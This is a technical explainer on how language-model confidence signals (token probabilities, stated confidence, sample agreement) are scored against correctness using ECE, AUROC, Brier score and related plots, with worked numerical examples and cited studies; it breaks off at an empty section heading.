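# Model confidence and correctness: why right and wrong answers get similar scores, and how grading shapes calibration studies

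## Confidence signals, correctness labels and the basic measures

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by producing text. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers therefore look for a confidence signal, which is any number that estimates how likely a given answer is to be correct.

To test a confidence signal, a researcher collects many answers, marks each one correct or incorrect, and compares the scores of the two groups. Often, many wrong answers score as high as the right ones. Part of this overlap comes from the model and part from how the researcher ran the comparison. Most of the statistics for separating these two sources are older than language models and come from weather forecasting, radiology and image classification.

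### Token confidence and stated confidence

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. It then adds one token to the end of the text and repeats the step. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give a probability of 0.8 to a token that begins "Canberra", 0.1 to one that begins "Sydney", and spread the rest over thousands of others.

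Token confidence is a signal computed from these probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the text before it:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ

Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so a long answer comes out with a low probability partly because it is long. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean over the t tokens:

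token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a token confidence (the geometric mean of its token probabilities) of 0.71. An answer of two tokens at 0.6 each has the same probability but a token confidence of 0.60. Kim and Kang (2026) use the geometric mean in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Other formulas are possible when the answer is a single verdict. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had models judge claims true or false. Their score was the difference between the total probability of all tokens expressing "true" and the total for "false". However, they counted the model as fully certain when its two most likely tokens gave the same verdict.

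Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is a number that the model writes when prompted for its confidence. Kim and Kang used a 2023 prompt by Tian and colleagues that instructs the model to write a short guess and, on its own line, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the guess is to be right. Other studies ask for a percentage and divide by 100. The model produces the number token by token, like any other text, so a stated 0.9 need not match the probability of the answer's own tokens. Some methods combine stated confidence with token probabilities. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, trained models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9, then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

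A third signal is agreement among repeated answers. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question several times and measured the share of answers that matched the most common one.

Which signal matters depends on who has access to it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that token probabilities exist for every answer a model generates, whereas someone has to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. But users and other programs that read the model's output get only its text.

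### The correctness label

A study also needs a correctness label for each answer, coded 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The correctness rule is the procedure that assigns this label, such as an exact match with a reference answer or grading by a second model. The choice of rule can change the results. The base rate is the share of answers labeled 1, which is the model's accuracy on the test set.

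The confidence score and the correctness label have to describe the same answer. Researchers can break this rule by computing token confidence for the dataset's reference answer and comparing it with a label for the answer the model wrote. Kim and Kang did this deliberately, and it often made token confidence look better at ranking the model's answers than it was.

Ten invented answers are enough to show how the measures work. Six are correct, so the base rate is 0.60.

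| Answer | Label | Stated confidence | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2 | correct | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | correct | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 | correct | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | correct | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 6 | correct | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 7 | incorrect | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 8 | incorrect | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 9 | incorrect | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | incorrect | 0.90 | 0.30 |

### Calibration and ECE

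Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Writing C for the confidence and Y for the label, a signal is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | C = p) = p for every value p.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) brought calibration to the attention of machine learning researchers. It showed that a small, older image classifier had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate one was far too confident.

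The stated confidence in the table is badly calibrated, with a mean of 0.92 when the accuracy is 0.60. Mean token confidence is 0.70, which is also too high, but by less.

Comparing two averages can hide errors that cancel, with some scores too high and others too low. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is meant to catch these. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each one. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

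ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. All ten stated values fall in the top bin, from 0.9 to 1.0, so their ECE is |0.60 − 0.92| = 0.32.

With the same ten bins, the ECE of token confidence is 0.312, which is hardly better, mostly because of the binning. The ten values fall into seven bins, five of which hold a single answer. Accuracy in those five bins is either 0 or 1, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is usually large however good the signal is. With two bins the ECE of token confidence drops to 0.158, and with one bin to 0.098. The ECE also depends on how values on a bin edge are assigned. Guo and colleagues put a value of exactly 0.90 in the lower of the two neighboring bins, while Kim and Kang put it in the upper. The first convention raises the ECE of token confidence to 0.332, making it look slightly worse than stated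 confidence, whose ECE is 0.32 under all of these choices.

Real studies have more data. Kim and Kang had 734 to 1,155 answers for each combination of model and dataset. When they replaced the ten bins with three other ways of estimating ECE, the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence changed by 0.027 or less on average. The choice of bins therefore seems to be a serious problem only for small samples.

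### Discrimination and AUROC

Discrimination is how well a signal gives correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. *CALIBER* (2026) and some other papers call it failure prediction. The common measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the name is harder than the idea. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win:

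AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

where C⁺ is the confidence of a random correct answer and C⁻ that of a random incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

This interpretation of the area comes from signal detection research. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained it to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. One reader had rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each normal scan with each abnormal one gave 2,958 pairs. Scoring each pair 1, ½ or 0 gave a total of 2,642 points, which divided by the number of pairs is an AUROC of 0.893.

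The ten answers make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. For stated confidence:

- Each of the three correct answers at 0.95 beats three incorrect ones and ties with one, for 3.5 points each.
- Each of the three correct answers at 0.90 ties with three incorrect ones and loses to one, for 1.5 points each.

The total is 15, so AUROC is 15/24 = 0.625. Half of the 24 pairs are ties. If ties scored zero, the result would be 9/24 = 0.375 and the signal would look worse than chance, so the rule for ties matters when a model uses only a few confidence values.

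Token confidence has no ties here. The correct answers at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 each rank above all four incorrect ones, those at 0.80 and 0.70 each rank above three, and the one at 0.40 ranks above only the incorrect answer at 0.30. That makes 19 points, so AUROC is 19/24 = 0.79.

We could not conclude much from a difference like this in a real sample of ten. The formula in Hanley and McNeil gives the 0.79 a standard error of about 0.15, nearly as large as the difference between the two signals. In a larger study, Del and colleagues measured the stated confidence of three reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. With one sample per question, AUROC averaged 0.57 on law questions and 0.79 on engineering questions.

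### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. For stated confidence, the six correct answers add 0.0375 to the sum and the four incorrect ones add 3.3325, so the score is 3.37/10 = 0.337. For token confidence, the correct answers add 0.5029 and the incorrect ones 1.4225, so the score is 0.193. In both cases, most of the penalty comes from high confidence in wrong answers.

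Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters under other scoring systems could do better by announcing something different from what they believed, and Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to. (The original adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure.) A line of algebra shows why it works. If an answer has a true probability p of being correct and receives confidence c, the expected squared error is

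p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on c, and the first is smallest when c equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The same algebra splits the Brier score of a whole set of answers into a part due to miscalibration and a remainder. Three of the four answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are correct, as are three of the six at 0.90. The gaps between confidence and accuracy, 0.20 and 0.40, account for 0.112 of the total score of 0.337. The other 0.225 would remain after perfect recalibration, because both groups contain right and wrong answers. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and discrimination, although papers often list it as a calibration measure.

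### Good on one measure, poor on another

Two more signals for the same ten answers show how much the measures can diverge. One assigns 0.60 to every answer. The other replaces each stated confidence value with the accuracy found at that value, so 0.95 becomes 0.75 and 0.90 becomes 0.50.

| Signal | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.320 | 0.625 | 0.337 |
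| Token confidence | 0.312 | 0.792 | 0.193 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0 | 0.500 | 0.240 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0 | 0.625 | 0.225 |

The constant signal has a perfect ECE but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this case. The constant also gets a better Brier score than the original stated confidence. The stated confidence carries some information about which answers are right, but the penalty for overconfidence outweighs it. Recalibration removes the ECE but does not change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The scores of right and wrong answers still overlap after recalibration, and miscalibration does not cause this overlap.

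Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models from several families whose confidence separated right from wrong predictions well but whose ECE was high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, where they trained a model with a reward that included a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted between a few commonly used confidence values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones any better.

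### Why the separation matters

Most practical uses of confidence involve a threshold. Guo and colleagues argued that in automated health care, control should pass to a doctor when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. The fact-checking system of Wang, Khalid and colleagues answers directly when its confidence scores are high and otherwise searches for evidence. Such thresholds help only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

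Suppose a system gives out answers with a token confidence of at least 0.70 and passes the rest to a person. In the example, it gives out six answers, five of them correct, and passes on four, three of them wrong. Stated confidence allows only one cut, between 0.90 and 0.95. With that cut, the system gives out four answers, three of them correct, and passes on six, three of them correct. Token confidence does no better if the system gives out only the four answers with the highest token confidence, since three of those are correct too. AUROC summarizes the ranking over all possible cuts, so a signal with a higher AUROC may not perform better at the cut someone plans to use.

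Researchers disagree about which property should take priority. Del and colleagues report only AUROC, arguing that models often state confidence on a distorted scale and that agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because a model that inflates all its scores by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. Reporting only AUROC seems right when a system's operator can set the threshold using answers with known labels, since only the order of the scores then matters. AUROC does not help a patient or a lawyer who reads "90% sure" next to a single answer and has no other scores to compare it with.

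## The overlap that even a perfectly calibrated signal shows

A calibrated signal gives some right and wrong answers the same score, unless all its scores are 0 or 1. If it gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, about ten of them are wrong, and those ten have the same score as the 90 right ones. Some overlap between right and wrong answers is therefore normal, and how much to expect depends on how widely the scores are spread.

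### Two ways to sort the same answers

The mathematics comes from weather forecasting. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, started from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which is a table of how often each forecast occurred together with each outcome. With language models, the forecasts are confidence scores and the outcomes are correctness labels. The stated confidence of the ten answers in the previous section gives this table:

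| Stated confidence | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The rows show the accuracy at each score, 3/4 and 3/6. The columns show how the scores are distributed among the correct and incorrect answers. Half of the correct answers have a confidence of 0.95, and so do a quarter of the incorrect ones.

Murphy and Winkler expressed these two readings as two factorizations of the joint distribution:

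P(C, Y) = P(Y | C) × P(C)

P(C, Y) = P(C | Y) × P(Y)

They called the first one the calibration-refinement factorization. P(Y | C) is the accuracy at each score, which is what calibration concerns, and P(C) is how often each score occurs. The second is the likelihood-base rate factorization. P(C | Y) is the distribution of scores among correct answers and among incorrect ones, and P(Y) is the base rate. AUROC depends only on P(C | Y), so Brown (2002) warns in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* that an analysis based on ROC curves alone ignores calibration and can make very unreliable forecasts look skillful.

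Both products describe the same table, so the two factors on the first line determine those on the second. For a calibrated signal, P(Y = 1 | C) is the score itself, so the overlap between the two groups depends only on P(C), the distribution of the scores.

### What calibration implies for the two groups

Let f(c) be the density of the scores over all answers, meaning the relative frequency of scores near c, and let p be the base rate. A share c of the answers at score c are correct, and the rest are incorrect. Dividing by the size of each group gives the densities within the groups:

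correct answers: c f(c) / p

incorrect answers: (1 − c) f(c) / (1 − p)

Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, states the same relation for any score, with the actual accuracy at that score in place of c. Both densities are positive at every score the signal uses strictly between 0 and 1, so right and wrong answers overlap there.

The group means follow from these densities. The mean of a calibrated signal equals the base rate p, so E[C²] = Var(C) + p², and

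mean of correct answers = E[C²] / p = p + Var(C) / p

mean of incorrect answers = (p − E[C²]) / (1 − p) = p − Var(C) / (1 − p)

gap between the means = Var(C) / (p(1 − p))

Scores between 0 and 1 with mean p have a variance of at most p(1 − p), reached only when every score is 0 or 1. The gap therefore runs from 0 for a constant score to 1 for a perfect one. Medical statisticians also use this ratio of the variance to its maximum, which *Quantifying degrees of necessity and of sufficiency in cause‐effect relationships* derives for calibrated models under the name explained variation.

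Brown's survey includes real forecasts that we can use to test the formula. Two forecasters estimated the probability of in-flight icing near large US cities, choosing from 13 permitted values. Their forecasts for 12 to 18 hours ahead were close to calibrated. The standard deviation of these forecasts was 0.18 and icing occurred 52% of the time, so the formula gives a gap of 0.13. The mean forecast was 0.59 when icing occurred and 0.45 when it did not, a gap of 0.14. Brown describes the distributions of forecasts for the two outcomes as overlapping to a large extent.

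When the signal is not calibrated, the gap is Cov(C, Y) / (p(1 − p)), where the covariance measures how much scores and labels vary together. The covariance equals the variance of the scores in a calibrated signal, but an overconfident signal's scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to correctness, and that extra variance does not widen the gap. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a method due to Yates that isolates this excess variance as noise.

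### From the spread of the scores to AUROC

AUROC has an equally short formula for a calibrated signal. Take two answers at random, with scores a and b. The probability that the first is correct and the second incorrect is a(1 − b), and the probability of the reverse is b(1 − a). The difference between these two probabilities is a − b. Averaging over all pairs gives

AUROC = ½ + E|C − C′| / (4p(1 − p))

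where E|C − C′| is the average distance between the scores of two randomly chosen answers.

Suppose the scores are spread uniformly from 0 to 1. Half the answers are then correct, and the densities at score c are 2c for correct answers and 2(1 − c) for incorrect ones. The mean scores are 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. Two randomly chosen scores differ by 1/3 on average, so AUROC is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83. A quarter of the wrong answers score above 0.5.

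A perfectly calibrated model can exceed an AUROC of 0.83 when its scores are not uniformly distributed. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (Chen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which biomarkers follow normal distributions in sick and healthy patients. A suitable transformation makes the resulting scores perfectly calibrated, whether the AUROC is near 0.5 or near 1. The example counters a researcher named Diamond, whose proof assumed uniform scores but was offered as showing that no perfectly calibrated model can exceed 0.83. Diamond concluded that a model must give up some calibration to discriminate better, and other medical investigators took up the idea.

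*Risk prediction for individual patients* (Van Dalen, 2026) showed how much the distribution matters. Each simulation gave each of 100,000 imaginary patients a risk score and used that score as the probability of the outcome, so the scores were calibrated by construction.

| Distribution of the calibrated scores | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Normal, centered on 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.72 |
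| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Two peaks, near 0 and near 1 | 0.93 |

The second row is the most relevant to a language model that rarely gives a confidence below one half. Such a signal could be perfectly calibrated and still give the incorrect answer the higher score in more than a quarter of comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer.

Van Dalen draws the stronger conclusion that if risk is normally distributed in the population, a tool with an AUROC above 0.67 must be inaccurate. Van Dalen seems to go too far by treating the spread of the scores as a fixed property of the patients. Calibration only requires that scores be right on average among patients who receive the same score. A better blood test might split a group with a 25% risk into two equal halves with risks of 5% and 45%. The new scores would be just as well calibrated and would discriminate better. Similarly,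 overlap in one calibrated signal from a language model does not rule out another signal that separates the same answers better.

*Model-Based ROC Curve* points out that a risk model's measured discrimination depends on both how valid the model is in a sample and the mix of cases in that sample. AUROCs from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

### A signal with two values

Language models often use only a few confidence values. Suppose that half of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, and that both values are calibrated:

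| Confidence | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 15 |

The base rate of correct answers is 0.80. Correct answers have a mean confidence of 0.8125 and incorrect ones 0.75, a gap of only 0.0625. A quarter of the wrong answers, 5 out of 20, have the higher score of 0.9.

There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 675 of them and ties in 750. Counting each tie as half a point gives 675 + 375 = 1,050 points, so the AUROC is 1,050 / 1,600 = 0.656. The short formula gives the same AUROC. Two random answers have different scores half of the time and then differ by 0.2, so the average distance is 0.1, and 0.5 + 0.1 / (4 × 0.16) = 0.656.

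Tasche gives an equivalent formula for signals with a limited number of values, which sums over the scores from lowest to highest. The printed sum starts at the second-lowest score, so it omits the ties at the lowest. In this example, that would lower the result to 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Starting the sum at the lowest score corrects the error.

Tasche calls the result the implied AUC because it comes from the scores alone, without any labels. Researchers can use it as a benchmark for the overlap they observe. The ten token confidence values in the previous section imply an AUROC of 0.80, and the measured value was 0.79. The overlap in that signal was about what we would expect from its spread, although ten answers are too few to establish much. The stated values, 0.95 for four answers and 0.90 for six, imply an AUROC of only 0.58. The measured AUROC was higher, at 0.625, because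 accuracy differed by 25 percentage points between the two values, which are only five points apart. A measured AUROC well below the implied one would suggest that the scores are miscalibrated or the labels are faulty.

### The Brier score in three parts

The previous section split the Brier score into a part due to miscalibration and a remainder. Murphy published a finer split in 1973, which Brown and Merkle and Hartman both set out:

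Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × (cᵢ − accᵢ)²

resolution = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × (accᵢ − p)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

The sums run over the distinct scores, and accᵢ is the accuracy among the nᵢ answers with score cᵢ. Reliability penalizes miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite its name. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each score departs from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and equals the Brier score from always giving that base rate as the confidence.

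For the two-valued signal, reliability is 0, resolution is 0.01 and uncertainty is 0.16, which give a score of 0 − 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.15. Although this signal is perfectly calibrated, it improves on a constant guess by only 0.01. For the original stated confidence of the ten answers, the three parts are 0.112, 0.015 and 0.24, which give the 0.337 of the previous section.

In a calibrated signal, the accuracy at each score equals the score, so resolution is Var(C). Dividing it by uncertainty gives 0.01 / 0.16 = 0.0625, which equals the gap between the group means. Forecasters call this ratio the Brier skill score, the proportional improvement over the constant guess. In Van Dalen's simulations, it was 0.09 for the normal scores, 0.33 for the uniform ones and 0.61 for those with peaks near 0 and 1.

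Merkle and Hartman observe that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, neither can be better than the other on both calibration and discrimination. This follows from arithmetic and is separate from Diamond's trade-off. If their Brier scores and uncertainty are equal, the forecaster with the lower penalty for miscalibration must also have lower resolution. A forecaster can still improve calibration and discrimination at once and get a better Brier score.

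### Complete overlap with perfect calibration

The extreme case is the constant signal from the previous section, which had an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its variance is zero, so right and wrong answers all get the same score and the gap between the two groups' means is zero. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) use the same case in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*.

They also give the opposite case, a model whose score is always slightly below 0.5 for negative cases and slightly above 0.5 for positive ones. If every wrong answer scores 0.49 and every right one 0.51, the groups do not overlap and AUROC is 1, but the ECE is 0.49 as long as the two scores fall into different bins. Since a model can be perfectly calibrated with complete overlap and very poorly calibrated with none, researchers cannot tell from overlapping histograms whether a model is overconfident.

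### Why recalibration leaves the overlap in place

Recalibrating the stated confidence in the previous section left its AUROC unchanged. The same holds whenever a strictly increasing function g turns each score c into a new score g(c). For any correct answer with score a and any incorrect one with score b,

- a > b exactly when g(a) > g(b)
- a = b exactly when g(a) = g(b)

Every win, tie or loss therefore stays what it was, and so does AUROC.

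Recalibration can, however, change the gap between the group means. In the ten-answer example, the mean stated confidence was 0.925 for correct answers and 0.9125 for incorrect ones, a gap of 0.0125. Recalibration made the gap five times as large, at 0.0625. The gap is therefore a poor way to compare signals on different scales.

Two common recalibration methods do not quite meet the condition. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the answer options by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With two options, the chosen option's new probability is a strictly increasing function of its old one. With more options, it also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability. Suppose the model gives its chosen option 0.60 on one question and the remaining 0.40 to a single other option. On another question, it gives its chosen option 0.62 and splits the rest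 equally among three others. A temperature of 2 turns the 0.60 into 0.55 and the 0.62 into 0.42, which reverses their order. Such reversals can change AUROC, though usually not by much.

Isotonic regression, the other method, finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. The usual algorithm, as Chen and colleagues describe it, sorts the answers by score and starts with each answer's label as its fitted value. Wherever a group of answers has a lower accuracy than the group just below it, the algorithm merges the two and assigns them their combined accuracy. The fitted function can be flat in places, where answers with different original scores become tied.

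Suppose ten answers have a confidence of 0.8, with six correct, ten have 0.9, with five correct, and ten have 1.0, with nine correct. Accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.5 as confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so isotonic regression merges those two groups at 11/20 = 0.55 and moves the third to 0.90. AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.675 because the merger turns some badly ordered pairs into ties. Isotonic regression can never lower AUROC on the answers used for fitting, but it can lower it on new answers if the merged scores differ in accuracy there.

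### Recalibrating the stated confidence of four models

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, recalibrated four language models in this way. They gave each model 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice with four options. In a separate step, they showed the model each question with the answer it had given, and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each class covered a range of 0.1, and its midpoint served as the stated confidence. The token confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. The researchers fitted both recalibrations on another 1,000 questions.

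| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, stated, after isotonic regression | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

(The paper's text gives the range after recalibration as 0.005 to 0.032, which does not fit the 0.001 it lists for GPT-4o.)

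Isotonic regression removed most of the ECE in all four models. The AUROCs for stated confidence were calculated from the original classes, and Kumaran and colleagues treat them as unchanged by the recalibration. This is strictly true only if the fit merged no classes, but mergers are unlikely to explain the AUROC gap between stated and token confidence, which was between 0.10 and 0.20 in every model. The paper also reports higher token confidence AUROCs, from 0.81 to 0.90, alongside the temperature fits on the other 1,000 questions. The difference is surprisingly large for two samples from one dataset, and only the lower token confidence AUROCs cover the same answers as the stated confidence.

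GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. If its recalibrated stated confidence were perfectly calibrated and still had an AUROC of 0.546, the short formula for AUROC implies that two randomly chosen answers would differ in confidence by only 0.04 on average. Most scores would be close to 0.64, so the signal would be nearly constant. For a perfectly calibrated signal with the AUROC of GPT-4o's token confidence, the average difference would be 0.23. Recalibration gives users a stated confidence that better matches how often GPT-4o is correct, but an operator who wants to catch wrong answers would gain more by switching to token confidence.

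## How plots of confidence by correctness are drawn and read

Very different sets of scores can produce the same AUROC, so researchers usually also plot the scores. A confidence-by-correctness plot shows the distribution of confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers. The way a researcher draws the plot affects how much the two groups seem to overlap.

### Histograms, density curves and violin plots

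The simplest plot is a pair of histograms. The researcher divides the confidence scale into bins and draws one bar per bin for the correct answers and another for the incorrect ones. A density curve replaces the bars with a smooth line, which software draws by placing a small bell-shaped bump at each answer's score and adding up the bumps. A violin plot turns the density curve on its side and mirrors it, so each group becomes a vertical shape that is wide where scores are common. Violin plots take up little room, so they suit comparisons of many models. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) uses them for nine models that answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam.

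These plots show where each group's scores lie and whether they have one peak or several. Density curves and violins usually hide the base rate because both groups get the same area or width, however many answers each contains.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) uses density curves to show the effect of training. The researchers asked three Qwen models factual questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Before training, the curves for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering correctly and for judging accurately whether they knew the answer. After training, confidence moved toward 1 for correct answers and toward 0 for incorrect ones. AUROC reached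 only about 0.75 even though the change in the curves looks dramatic, so an incorrect answer still scored higher than a correct one in about a quarter of comparisons. The largest model correctly answered 36% of the questions it said it didn't know.

### The ROC curve, the reliability diagram and the Murphy diagram

A researcher can build the ROC curve from the two histograms. For any cut on the confidence scale, the hit rate is the share of correct answers above the cut, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrect answers above it. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every cut, from the highest to the lowest, traces a curve from the bottom left corner to the top right. AUROC is the area under this curve.

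In the ten-answer example of the first section, half of the correct answers and a quarter of the incorrect ones lie above a cut between the stated values 0.90 and 0.95, which gives a point at (0.25, 0.50). The area under the straight lines from that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.625, the same AUROC we got by counting pairs. As *HMeta-d* explains, the curve bows sharply upward when the two distributions barely overlap and stays close to the diagonal when they overlap heavily. The curve shows where on the scale the signal discriminates, which AUROC does not, but it doesn't show the base rate or the scores themselves.

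The reliability diagram instead groups answers by score and plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated signal lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. The diagram does not show how many answers have each score unless the researcher adds a histogram. The constant signal from the earlier sections appears as a single point on the diagonal, so it looks perfect even though it gives every answer the same score.

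In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend combining these two plots with a Murphy diagram to form a triptych. Suppose a user accepts an answer only when its confidence is above a threshold θ, which is higher the more a wrong answer would harm that user. Each accepted wrong answer counts as a loss of 2θ, and each rejected right answer as a loss of 2(1 − θ). The Murphy diagram plots the average loss for every θ from 0 to 1. Its height at θ = 0.5 is the share of answers that are either wrong but accepted or right but rejected, and the area under the curve is the Brier score. A signal whose curve is lower than another's at every θ is the better signal for every user.

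The three plots can rank signals differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues, for example, compare forecasts of solar flares. A forecast from the Korean Space Weather Agency was well calibrated but discriminated poorly, while one from Trinity College Dublin discriminated better but was badly calibrated. The Dublin forecast had the lower loss for thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean one for thresholds above 0.50. The Korean forecast had the better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193), but a user whose threshold is 0.2 would have a lower loss with the Dublin forecast.

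Dimitriadis and colleagues also object to the usual way of drawing reliability diagrams, because the curve can change with the choice of bins. They use isotonic regression to choose the bins automatically, and apply the same method to the ROC curve, where it removes the dents that appear when accuracy falls as confidence rises. Isotonic regression never lowers AUROC on the answers used to fit it, so this correction could make a signal look better than it is on a small test set. It therefore seems wise to show the original curve too.

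### Four typical shapes

Sometimes the scores for correct and incorrect answers both cluster at the top of the scale. This shows that the model gives high scores, but not whether the scores are useful. In the medical study, the best cutoff for GPT-3.5's stated confidence was 98%, and 95% of its correct answers and 91% of its incorrect ones were above it. The AUROC was 0.52, so the ranking was nearly random. GPT-4o's token confidence was also skewed toward the top, but it ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.87. Whether such high scores are overconfident depends on the base rate of correct answers.

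A plot is more encouraging when correct answers form a sharp peak at high confidence and incorrect answers are widely spread. Bentegeac and colleagues saw a similar pattern in token confidence. Models often put almost all the probability on one option when they were right, and often divided it among several when they were wrong. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are correct, 95% of the correct ones score above 0.9, and the incorrect ones are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Rejecting everything below 0.9 would remove 18 of the 20 wrong answers and only four of the 80 right ones, leaving two wrong answers among the highest scores.

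When the two humps have similar shapes and the one for correct answers is further to the right, correct answers get higher confidence on average. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the distance between the humps relative to their width. Bell curves of equal width give an AUROC of 0.76 if their centers are one standard deviation apart and 0.92 if they are two apart. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) uses a drawing of two humps to distinguish discrimination, which is the distance between the humps, from bias, which is the overall level of confidence and moves both humps together.

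A small cluster of incorrect answers with the highest confidence scores is easy to overlook and may barely lower AUROC. If 90% of the wrong answers score below every right answer and the other 10% score above every right answer, AUROC is 0.90, but the most confident answers are all wrong. The cluster could come from a false belief, one type of question, or correct answers that the correctness rule marked wrong, and someone has to read the answers to find out which.

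Errors can also cluster by type of question without standing out in the plot. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, had GPT-4.1 nano choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in 108 trials with invented patients. AUROC was 0.876, and the model made seven errors. Five of them came from the nine trials that mixed moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline with conflicting signs, even though the model's mean confidence in those nine trials was 73%.

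### Choices that change the impression

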